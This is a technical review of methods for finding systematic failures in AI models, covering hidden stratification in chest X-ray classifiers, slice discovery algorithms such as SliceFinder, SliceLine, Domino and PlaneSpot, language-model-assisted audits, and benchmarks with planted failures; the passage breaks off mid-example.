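# Finding systematic failures in AI models: slice discovery algorithms, model-assisted audits and human analysis

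## Systematic failures and three ways of finding them

An AI model has a systematic failure when, on some recognisable kind of input, it does markedly worse than on others or shows an unwanted behaviour markedly more often. For example, an image classifier might do worse on photos taken in snow, and a chatbot on requests in dialect. Developers usually judge a model by its average score on a test set, which can be high even if the model fails most of the time on a rare kind of input. People have long looked for systematic failures by hand. Researchers have also written programs that search test results for them, and more recently have used language models to look for them.

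### What an average leaves out

The name for the problem, hidden stratification, comes from radiology. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes by eye and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were very often ones without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After the radiologist labelled the test images for drains, the AUC turned out to be 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Four in five of the positive images showed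 a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains subgroups that nobody has labelled, and the model may do badly on one of them. The gap shows where the network fails, but not entirely why. The network probably used the drain as a cue, but small untreated collapses are also harder to see, and radiologists miss them too.

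The drain gap varies from model to model, so each model has to be checked separately. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models, five of which did better on images with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of one of the six and measured a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812. That result deserves some caution, because when they inspected five images listed in the data as drain-free by eye, they found drains in three. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), a commercial detector did no worse in any of the subgroups tested, drains included.

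Choosing the model with the highest average accuracy doesn't protect against systematic failures either. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The most accurate model overall, at 69.8%, found 38% of the collapsed lungs, while a model with 62.0% overall accuracy found 67%. Two others found none of the 432 collapsed lungs, but their overall accuracy was so close to guessing that it should have been enough to deter a buyer.

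Sometimes an auditor can name the groups beforehand. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians by gender and skin type and ran three commercial gender classifiers on them. Overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%, but they were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The audit worked because they suspected that skin type and gender mattered and labelled both. The X-ray collection had no labels for drains, so a routine breakdown by age or sex could not have exposed the gap. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly criticises current medical practice for still mostly dividing test data by attributes already on record.

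### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a team runs a chatbot on 1,000 varied prompts and 120 of the answers fail, an error rate of 12%. Fifty of the prompts contain a prohibition, such as "do not mention the price", and the chatbot fails on 20 of them. The error rate is 40% on prompts with a prohibition and 10.5% (100 of 950) on the rest. If the team reduced the error rate on prompts with a prohibition to that of the rest, the overall error rate would fall only from 12% to 10.5%.

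The 50 prompts form a *slice*, a subset of inputs that share a property a person can name. *Coherence* is the degree to which the members of a group fit one description. The *performance gap* is the difference between the error rate on the slice and the error rate on a stated comparison group. The gap is 29.5 percentage points against the other 950 prompts but 28 against all 1,000, because the full set includes the slice. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the data, the gap against the full set equals (1 − *p*) times the gap against the rest. The difference is trivial for a small slice, but when a slice covers half the data, the gap against the full set is only half the gap against the rest.

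*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) compares a slice with the rest of the data, while *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the whole class to which its images belong. Researchers must also choose how large a gap has to be before it counts. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* illustrates its definition with a threshold of 20 points, and *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses 10. The prohibition slice meets both thresholds, but with 12 failures instead of 20 it would meet only the lower one.

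A *failure hypothesis* is a verbal statement of where or how the model fails that new data can confirm or refute. An example is "the chatbot fails markedly more often when the prompt forbids something". This hypothesis applies to prompts beyond the original 50. If most of those 50 also happen to be long, "the chatbot fails on long prompts" fits the evidence about as well. Telling the two hypotheses apart requires new prompts, both short ones with prohibitions and long ones without. Choosing the wrong hypothesis wastes money, as in Johnson and colleagues' example of a car company that collects photographs of stop signs in snow to fix a weakness its model never had.

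The examples in a slice must share something besides a high error rate. A random 20 of the 120 failures have an error rate of 100%, well above 40%, but they have nothing in common except that the model failed on them, and nobody can know that about a new prompt before running it. Johnson and colleagues used random sets of misclassified images as the baseline for an algorithm to beat. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a related check on a standard collection of everyday photographs, in which each broad class contains five narrower ones. Accuracy differed widely between the real subclasses, but when the researchers shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of it came from what the pictures showed.

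Looking only at the failures can also mislead. A property that 90% of all prompts share will appear in about 90% of the failures even if it has no effect. The prohibition stands out because it occurs in 17% of the failures (20 of 120) but only 3.4% of the successes (30 of 880).

### Algorithms, language models and people

A slice discovery algorithm takes a model's results on a dataset and returns groups of inputs with many errors, without anyone specifying in advance what the inputs in each group share. Errors are defined by the dataset's labels, so a correct answer counts as an error if its label is wrong. The groups often have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what their members have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried ordinary clustering on their X-ray network's internal features. It produced a low-error cluster in which 84% of the images showed drains and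 a high-error cluster in which 17% did, a strong hint that the network did worse on images without drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the same procedure did not produce a useful separation.

In a model-assisted audit, a language model proposes failures and often tests them too. It has access to the *target model* being audited and usually a brief describing the behaviour of interest. Some audits also provide a list of known errors. More ambitious audits use an *investigator agent*, a language model that questions the target over many steps, using tools and adapting its prompts to the answers. The audit produces a written failure hypothesis and the exchanges that support it. A *judge model*, another language model, commonly decides whether each response shows the behaviour by applying a written criterion, so a poorly written criterion distorts every count based on those decisions.

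People can also explore a model's behaviour themselves. They start with what they can see, such as a page of errors or a chat window, and what they know of the field, and they end with hypotheses in words. They may decide case by case what counts as a failure. The radiologist who spotted the drains worked like this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it error auditing and contrast it with labelling every subgroup in advance, which protects only against failures that someone thought to list. Error auditing can find other failures, but it depends on the auditor noticing them, and a rare subgroup is easy to overlook. It is also slow. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues show all 155 mistakes that a widely used image classifier made in identifying cars, and invite readers to find the pattern. A pattern is hard to see, and several of the "mistakes"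 are cars that the dataset had labelled as something else.

Real audits often mix these approaches. An algorithm may form the groups, a language model may describe them, and a person may then accept or reject the descriptions. Errors can enter at any of these steps.

### Measuring success

The *discovery rate* is the share of a model's true systematic failures that a method finds. A *false discovery* is a reported systematic failure that is not real, and the *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false discoveries among all reports, meaning the average over many such audits. Suppose a model has ten true systematic failures and an audit reports eight, of which six are real and distinct. The discovery rate is 60%, and 25% of this audit's reports are false. Both rates are needed to judge a method, because one that reported every possible failure would have a discovery rate of 100% but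 also many false discoveries.

*Analyst bias* is the effect of an analyst's expectations, first guesses or choices on the result. It has no standard measure, but researchers can gauge it by giving several analysts the same material and comparing their reports, or by changing the first guess and checking whether the report changes. Both tests work on language models as well as on people. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite confirmation bias as a reason to prefer algorithms to manual inspection. This is a fair argument about the search, but a person still chooses the dataset, and a person or model still names the groups.

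Every approach can mistake chance variation for a real failure. A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real gap (a true null). For *m* independent tests of true nulls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*m* (Weisstein, *Multiple Comparisons Problem*). That chance is 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty, and Chung and colleagues point out that a search for slices may involve hundreds or thousands of tests.

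A random group of 50 from the 1,000 prompts contains six failures on average, and about 3% of such groups contain 11 or more. An analyst who tries 100 irrelevant properties, each shared by 50 prompts, should therefore expect about three slices with an error rate of 22% or higher, nearly double the average, by chance alone. The prohibition slice has 20 failures in 50, which chance produces less than once in a million draws, so it would remain statistically significant even after testing many properties.

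Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) note in *Measurement Under Selection* that a pattern also tends to look stronger than it is when analysts use the same data to pick it and to measure its strength. Analysts can separate these steps by using *held-out data*, examples they set aside while forming hypotheses and use only to check them. A real weakness should show up again in these examples, whereas a chance cluster of errors mostly will not. To see how much this helps, Repantis and colleagues shuffled a language model's errors at random, so that any pattern was false by construction. In the worst of their three audits, their procedure selected at least one pattern 23.0% of the time before the held-out check and 8.5% after it. With a standard correction for the number of tests, the final figure was 1.4%.

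Holding examples out to check a hypothesis leaves fewer to search. The check also does nothing about faulty labels, which are as common in the held-out examples as in the rest. Where inputs are easy to produce, as prompts are, an analyst can write new ones to fit the hypothesis instead of holding examples out.

### What different studies can show

Counting the failures that a method missed requires a complete list of the model's failures, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore test methods on models with *planted failures*, which they introduce on purpose. Eyuboglu and colleagues, for instance, selected celebrity photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly classified 99.1% of the people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those without a tie who wore eyeglasses. Researchers can then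 check whether an algorithm finds that slice, and repeating the test over many models gives a discovery rate. However, a trained model may have other weak slices that nobody planted, so a report that misses the planted one can still be true. Planted failures may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise naturally.

Experiments with people show what analysts conclude from the material they are given. Johnson and colleagues collected 180 written hypotheses from 15 participants and checked each against further images that matched the description. Such a study can measure how often people are wrong and how much they disagree about the same slice, but not how many failures they all overlooked.

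Searches of real models show which failures turn up when no researcher has planted them. New data can expose a false report, but researchers can't measure the discovery rate because they don't know the full set of failures. This also makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. Repantis and colleagues confirmed no error patterns in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. Their simulations suggest that, with so few questions, they would have confirmed a real gap of 10 points less than 4% of the time.

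## How slice discovery algorithms work

Slice discovery algorithms differ in how they decide which inputs belong together. Some search combinations of attributes already recorded for each input. Others cluster similar inputs. More recent ones take suggestions from a language model and test them on the data. Different algorithms can therefore group the same errors into different slices.

A small invented dataset shows how this happens. A classifier fails to recognise the dog in 60 of 400 photos, an error rate of 15%. A file records whether each photo shows day or night and a park or a street, but not what surrounds the dog. The table gives the errors in each group.

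| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | 6 of 150 | 14 of 50 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Dog with people | 4 of 120 | 12 of 40 | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Dog behind a fence | 18 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Total | 28 of 300 (9.3%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

Parks and streets have the same number of photos and the same number of errors in every cell. The classifier does poorly on night photos and on dogs behind fences, but the file covers only one of these weaknesses.

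### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Chung and colleagues wrote SliceFinder for data in the form of a table, with a row for each example and a column for each attribute. It describes a slice by one or more conditions, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". The program first turns numerical columns into ranges, because a slice like "age is exactly 30" would usually be too small to matter. For each slice *S* it computes an effect size:

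effect size = √2 × (*L*_S − *L*_rest) / √(σ²_S + σ²_rest)

Here *L* is the average loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, and σ² is the variance of the loss between examples. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the average loss is the error rate. For the night photos, the gap is 22.7 percentage points (32% minus 9.3%) and the effect size is 0.58, a bit more than half a standard deviation.

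Because the formula compares a slice with everything outside it, one slice can have a higher loss than another but a lower effect size. Chung and colleagues tested a model that predicts income from census data. Its loss was 0.45 for people in professional occupations and 0.41 for men, but the effect size was 0.18 for the professionals and 0.28 for men. Men were compared with women, who made up the other third of the data and had a loss of only 0.22.

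SliceFinder begins with slices defined by a single condition. It reports a slice if it reaches a minimum effect size and passes a significance test corrected for the number of tests. Otherwise it adds another condition and tests again. It doesn't subdivide reported slices, since the parts would be smaller and harder to describe. With a minimum effect size of 0.5, it reports "night" for the dog photos, then tests "day in a park" and "day on a street", finds that neither qualifies, and stops. Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, but a tree divides the data into parts that don't overlap, so it finds at most one of two overlapping slices.

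Stopping at "night" can hide where the problem lies. Suppose that 30 of the 32 night errors occurred in parks and only two on streets. The error rate would be 60% in parks at night and 4% on streets at night, but SliceFinder would still report "night" and look no further. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise the rule for this reason. Their program gives each slice a score and returns the slices with the highest scores:

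score = α × (*e*_S / *e* − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / |*S*| − 1)

The first part raises a slice's score when its error rate *e*_S is high compared with the overall rate *e*. The second part lowers the score when the slice's size |*S*| is small compared with the dataset of *n* examples. The user sets the balance with α. At α = 0.95, "night" scores 0.93. If most of the night errors occurred in parks, "night in a park" would score 2.50 and come first. With the errors evenly split, as in the table, it scores 0.73. SliceLine would still list "night in a park" and "night on a street" below "night", so the user would see the same weakness three times.

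The weight α has to be well above one half. The published algorithm lists 0.5 as its default, but at that value the formula simplifies to ½ × (*n* / |*S*|) × (*q* − 1), where *q* is the slice's share of all errors. Since *q* can't exceed 1, no slice can score above zero, and SliceLine returns nothing because it requires a positive score. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments.

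Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Twenty attributes with four values each allow 76,080 slices of up to three conditions. SliceLine can skip many of them because adding a condition never increases the number of examples or errors in a slice, even though it may raise the error rate. For instance, if "night" contained only three of the 60 errors, no slice within it that met the program's minimum of 32 photos could score above zero, so SliceLine would skip them all without computing their scores. It never skips a slice that belongs among the top results, so its search is exact, whereas SliceFinder stops once it has found as many slices as the user requested. In their largest test, Sagadeeva and Boehm searched 192 million rows in under 45 minutes on a computer cluster.

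Neither program can report the fences, because the file has no column for them. If it did, the fence slice would have an effect size of 1.23 and a SliceLine score of 2.40, well above those for "night". Photographs and free text rarely come with such columns.

### Clustering in a learned representation

Clustering algorithms don't need recorded attributes. They use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar numbers. But clustering on similarity alone doesn't account for whether the model was right. When Chung and colleagues tried it as a baseline, the clusters' average effect size was around zero.

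Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each example's loss to its embedding as one more number often failed, probably because one number has little influence among hundreds. They designed Domino to model errors separately. Domino first computes embeddings with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts that places both in the same space. CLIP handles specialised images poorly, so for chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity the team used networks trained on those data and the accompanying doctors' reports. Domino reduces embeddings with more than about 256 dimensions to 128.

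Next, Domino fits a mixture model. This assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden groups, and that each group has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising

ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

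where *z*_i is the embedding of example *i*, *y*_i its true label and *ŷ*_i the model's prediction. P(S_j) is the share of examples in group *j*, and the other terms give the probability of that embedding, label and prediction within the group. The procedure alternates between two steps until the result settles. It estimates how likely each example is to belong to each group, then updates the groups' typical values.

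The exponent γ determines how much labels and predictions count relative to position. Suppose one group contains mainly dogs behind fences, with a 60% error rate, and another mainly dogs alone, with a 10% error rate. All the labels are "dog", so only the predictions differ. For a misclassified photo, the prediction term is 6 times as large for the fence group as for the lone-dog group (0.6 versus 0.1). Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises this factor to about 60 million, so the photo joins the fence group unless its position fits the lone-dog group far better. For a correctly classified photo, the prediction term is 2.25 times as large for the lone-dog group (0.9 versus 0.4), and the exponent raises this factor to about 3,300. A high γ thus pushes correctly classified photos out of the high-error groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the slices seem incoherent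 and raising it when the model doesn't underperform on them.

The procedure also needs a starting guess. Domino starts each group with examples that share the same label and the same prediction, such as dogs classified as cats, because an ordinary clustering of the embeddings produced groups that mixed correct answers with errors. It then fits 25 groups and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. This measure could miss a group of ten dogs classified as cats and ten cats classified as dogs, since the two mixes would be identical, but the starting guess makes such a group unlikely.

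Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings of the examples in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, so that a slice of dog photos isn't just described as "dog". It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For everyday photos, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. If no candidate phrase describes the failure, the slice will get a misleading label, even if Domino grouped the right examples.

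*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, a simpler method that handles one class at a time and uses the classifier's internal features instead of CLIP's. PlaneSpot reduces these features to two dimensions with scvis, a tool biologists use to identify cell types, which also involves finding small groups in data with many dimensions. It rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight *w*. Adding a single number is more promising here than in the full embedding because it is one of three coordinates instead of one of hundreds.

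PlaneSpot then fits a mixture of Gaussians, bell-shaped clouds of points, to the three coordinates. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit but penalises every extra cluster. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster containing only one misclassified photo has an error rate of 100% but a product of only 1, so tiny clusters don't automatically come first.

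Suppose the dog classifier's features form three clusters, for dogs alone, dogs with people and dogs behind fences, and darkness barely changes a photo's position within its cluster. With a small weight on confidence, PlaneSpot returns these three clusters. The fence cluster ranks first with a score of 0.60 × 24 = 14.4, followed by dogs alone (0.10 × 20 = 2.0) and dogs with people (0.10 × 16 = 1.6). The night failures don't show up, because night photos make up a quarter of every cluster. SliceFinder found the night failures but missed the fence failures, so each algorithm correctly identifies only one of the two problems.

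If a clustering algorithm gives more weight to errors, it might put the 20 misclassified photos of dogs alone in their own cluster. That cluster would have an error rate of 100%, although the classifier recognises the dog in 90% of such photos. Plumb and colleagues warn that an algorithm that selects errors can make a model seem to fail on a kind of image that it usually gets right. The cluster would still contain a clue, because 14 of its 20 photos show night scenes, compared with 36 of the 180 correctly classified photos of dogs alone. But someone would have to look at the correctly classified photos too to notice the difference.

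Other clustering algorithms differ mainly in the representation they use and in how they take errors into account:

- GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the examples of each class separately in the trained model's feature space. A second round of training then uses the clusters to improve performance on the weakest groups. The clusters don't always match the categories people use. In a collection of skin images, the algorithm often spread pictures without a patch on the skin over several clusters.
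- The algorithm in *The Spotlight* (2021) looks only for regions of high loss. It gives the examples near a chosen point more weight, then adjusts the point and the width of the region to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. Eyuboglu and colleagues required each region to cover at least 2% of the data, as the algorithm's developers recommend. Because loss doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, one region can contain both.
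- InfEmbed groups errors by their likely cause in the training data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason". For each test example, they estimate how its loss would change if the model were retrained without a given training example. They compress these estimates into short vectors and cluster them.
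- MCSD makes coherence part of the quantity that it maximises. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each example to its nearest neighbours and look for a set with both high losses and many links inside it.

The mathematics of InfEmbed helps explain what Domino's weight γ does. If only the model's last layer is considered, InfEmbed tends to group two test examples together when the product (*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) × *x*·*x*′ is large. Here *x* is an example's last-layer representation, *y* its true label and *p* the predicted probabilities, and the primes mark the second example. The first factor is large when the model makes the same kind of mistake on both examples, and the second when their representations are similar. Wang and colleagues therefore get groups with similar errors without choosing a weight. But the user needs the training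 data and access to the model's internals, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions.

MCSD gives each example a weight *w*_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ_i *w*_i *l*_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j *w*_i *w*_j *q*_ij

where *l*_i is the loss and *q*_ij is 1 if example *j* is among the nearest neighbours of example *i*, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the importance of coherence. The user also chooses what share of the data the slice may cover. If the dog photos' owner chose 5%, or 20 photos, the slice could include at most half of the fence photos. With 20%, or 80 photos, it would include at least 40 others. MCSD returns a slice of the chosen size even if the model has no systematic failure. To find further slices, Yu and colleagues remove the first one and run the algorithm again. Because it works from losses instead of predicted classes, it can also analyse object detectors, which locate objects in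 images.

A clustering algorithm's success depends on whether its representation separates the failing inputs from the others. The target model's own features are useful when the model relies on a misleading cue, because they probably encode that cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a classifier's own features came much closer to matching the performance of CLIP's in such cases than on rare or mislabelled slices. If a model has never learned to distinguish a rare subgroup, its features may not separate that subgroup from other inputs.

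*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) adapts the mixture model to text classifiers in a program called Edisa. Edisa replaces Domino's label and predicted class with the predicted probabilities and their difference from the correct answer. If the correct answer is (0, 1), a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) gives a difference of (−0.9, 0.9), while (0.55, 0.45) gives (−0.55, 0.55). Domino treats both as the same mistake, but Edisa can separate confident errors from near misses. Each of the three quantities (embedding, difference and probabilities) follows a Gaussian distribution within a group, and each has its own weight. Hua and colleagues report that this makes Edisa easier to tune than Domino.

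Text also makes it easier to explain a group, because software can detect many properties of text. Edisa, a method from Hua and colleagues, forms groups by clustering. It then checks 38 known features, including sentence length, negation and the people or places mentioned, and reports those that occur significantly more often in a high-error group. In one example, a grammar classifier wrongly accepted several sentences with faulty superlatives, such as "That's a most kind answer that I ever heard".

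### Testing hypotheses from a language model

Clustering methods name a group only after forming it, and there may be no name that fits. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) give "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the descriptions that can result. Their method, *HiBug2*, uses a model that handles both images and text, a version of GPT, to suggest attributes before any images are grouped. These attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. HiBug2 prompts the model for attributes directly, for differences between pairs of images, and for what could make one category look like another. It then fixes a list of values for each attribute and assigns every image one value from each list.

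HiBug2 then enumerates slices much as SliceLine does. It starts with single attributes, adds one at a time and drops any combination with fewer than ten images. It then removes slices on which the target model does better than on the larger slices that contain them. This filter is weak because adding an irrelevant attribute lowers the measured accuracy about half the time by chance. Chen and colleagues report about 500 distinct error slices for CLIP as an image classifier, but some of them may well be due to chance, since a slice can have as few as ten images.

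A language model can also propose attributes based on evidence about the errors. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) takes the images of one class and subtracts the average representation of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. The difference points towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the others lack. LADDER converts this difference into CLIP's space, or a medical equivalent, and retrieves the 100 or 200 best-matching sentences from a collection of captions or radiology reports. A language model reads these sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, it also writes sentences describing how that attribute might appear in an image.

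To test the proposal, LADDER averages the embeddings of these sentences and finds the images that match the average poorly and so probably lack the attribute. It counts these images as an error slice if their error rate is at least 10 points above that of the whole class. On chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, which led LADDER to the model's known weakness on patients without them.

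For the dog photos, the retrieved captions would probably mention daylight and open lawns. The language model could then propose that the classifier needs daylight and a clear view of the dog. Both proposals would pass, because the error rate is 32% at night and 60% behind fences, compared with 15% overall. LADDER could therefore find both weaknesses if the captions mention them. Failures caused by something present in the image may be harder for LADDER to express, because it has to describe "behind a fence" as the absence of something else.

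*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, first released as SliceLens, for models that locate or outline objects. A language model proposes some hypotheses from general knowledge, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and others from captions of a sample of the images. A vision-language model then answers yes or no to whether each object fits a hypothesis. The matching score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

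To test a hypothesis, GH-ESD keeps the objects that score above 0.5 for it and sorts them by score. It then moves a window along the list and fits a straight line within each window to see whether errors become more frequent as the score rises. If the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, it accepts the hypothesis. Because it doesn't compare these objects with those that don't fit the hypothesis, it suits a property that comes in degrees, such as darkness, better than one that is usually either present or absent, such as a fence. If all fence photos score close to 1, there may be no trend to find even though the classifier fails on 60% of them.

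Taking the steepest slope also makes the test easy to pass by chance. A window may contain as few as five objects. If their scores run evenly from 0.80 to 0.90 and the model fails on the two with the highest scores, the slope is 12, sixty times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also describe a stricter version that requires a significant result and a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error.

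These methods can find only what the language model proposes. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical hip-fracture detector that relies on a faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner. The pattern is hard to see, and captions and general lists of difficulties are unlikely to mention it. InfEmbed might still group the affected X-rays, because the same training images would influence the model's predictions for them. Ghosh and colleagues partly address this problem by also giving the language model the technical data stored with medical images, which works if the file records the relevant detail.

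The names can also come from the target model itself. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those concepts to predict a class. Because the class depends on the concepts, changing one of them shows how much it matters. CB-SLICE sets each concept to absent and then to present, and computes

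*T* = (1 − *c*) × D(*ŷ*_absent ‖ *ŷ*) + *c* × D(*ŷ*_present ‖ *ŷ*)

where *c* is the model's predicted probability that the concept is present, *ŷ* is the original prediction and D measures how far the changed prediction is from it. For each class, CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average *T* among the misclassified examples. It then clusters those examples by the model's scores for these concepts. To name a cluster, it repeats the experiment and picks the concepts whose change would most often move examples out of the cluster.

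Konforti and colleagues argue that these explanations are more faithful than those of a separate language model, because they come from the computation that produced the error. However, the method works only for models built this way, and it can't name a cause missing from their list of concepts. It also clusters only errors, without comparing them to correct answers.

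## Benchmarks with planted failures: how many slices algorithms find

In two early benchmarks with planted failures, Domino found 36% of the slices in its developers' own benchmark from 2022, and PlaneSpot found 88% in SpotCheck, a 2023 benchmark that uses computer-drawn shapes. The two figures aren't comparable, because the researchers planted different kinds of failures and had different rules for when a returned group matched a planted slice.

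### Planting a failure in a classifier

Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures by changing the training data in one of three ways:

- For a rare slice, they reduced one subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class, so that the model had few examples to learn from.
- For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the class tended to occur together with another attribute, as neckties did with eyeglasses. The model could then learn to use the attribute as a cue and fail wherever the cue was misleading.
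- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of the examples in a subclass.

They chose these three types after collecting 13 published cases of systematic failure. Seven involved a misleading correlation, five a rare subgroup and one faulty labels.

Changing the training data doesn't always produce a failure, so Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a trained model only if its accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the slice than elsewhere. This left 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and a known slice. Of these, 984 used everyday photos or portraits, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. More than half (706) had correlation slices.

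They also simulated models by drawing predictions at random, with 40% correct inside the slice and 75% or 80% correct outside it. The errors outside the slice follow no pattern, so there is probably no other slice to find. Scores were often higher on these simulated models than on trained ones, which may have weaknesses that nobody planted and a smaller gap in accuracy between the planted slice and the rest of the data.

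### Domino's benchmark and the ten best matches

To score an algorithm, Eyuboglu and colleagues take the ten test examples that best fit each group it returns and count how many belong to the planted slice. The highest share in any group is the algorithm's precision at ten. For example, if seven of one group's ten examples come from the planted slice and no other group has more, the score is 0.7. They count a slice as identified if the score exceeds a threshold, but their paper doesn't specify the threshold.

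Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier algorithms. Eyuboglu and colleagues also report that it produced the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. In the detailed results, which cover only the photos and count synonyms as correct, Domino's first choice of name was right for 34.7% of rare slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 41.0% of correlation slices. The right name was among its first ten choices for about half of the slices of each type.

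Domino did best on rare and noisy-label slices. On correlation slices, it lost to a much simpler baseline that only grouped examples by true label and prediction. If the correlation is strong, most of the model's false alarms may come from the planted slice, so putting all false alarms in one group is enough to score well. An analyst who suspects a misleading cue could therefore start by looking through the false alarms and the misses separately.

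Judging a group by its ten best examples leaves out most of the group. Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the whole matched group belonged to the known slice. When they ran Domino on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photos with misleading backgrounds, its precision at ten was 0.53, but only 5% of the matched groups' members belonged to the known slices.

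The criterion also doesn't measure how much of the slice the algorithm has found. Ten photos of men with glasses would get a perfect score for the slice "people with glasses". Plumb and colleagues noticed this mismatch in the examples published with Domino, where the group for "smiling people" contained smiling women. A user might wrongly conclude that the model was biased against women.

Finally, only the best group counts toward the score, so an algorithm isn't penalized for returning false groups, and returning more groups improves its chances. If a planted slice makes up 10% of the data and an algorithm returns 25 random groups of ten examples, the best group will contain about three examples from the slice on average, for a score of around 0.3.

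### SpotCheck and its measures

Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck to measure false discoveries as well, which requires a complete list of the model's failures. A program draws images of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and a classifier decides whether each image contains a square. Six to eight features vary from image to image, such as the colour of the circle or the texture of the background. The images in a planted slice share values for five to seven of these features, such as a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text.

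The researchers gave every training image in each planted slice the wrong label. The resulting models were right about 99% of the time outside these slices and almost never inside them. Models this accurate elsewhere could not have another large weakness, so the planted slices were effectively a complete list of their failures.

Plumb and colleagues call a slice a blindspot. Their first measure, blindspot precision, is the share of a returned group *G* that lies in a true slice *S*:

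precision(*G*, *S*) = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|

If this is at least 0.8, the group belongs to the slice. Blindspot recall is the share of the slice covered by all the groups that belong to it, taken together:

recall(*S*) = |(union of the groups belonging to *S*) ∩ *S*| / |*S*|

The slice counts as found if its recall is also at least 0.8. The discovery rate is the share of true slices found, and the false discovery rate here is the share of returned groups that belong to no true slice.

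Suppose a dog classifier fails on 50 photos of dogs in snow and 40 photos of dogs in water, and an algorithm returns four groups that don't overlap.

| Group | Photos | In snow | In water | Highest precision | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0.96 | Snow |
| B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.90 | Snow |
| C | 30 | 0 | 24 | 0.80 | Water |
| D | 20 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 | Neither |

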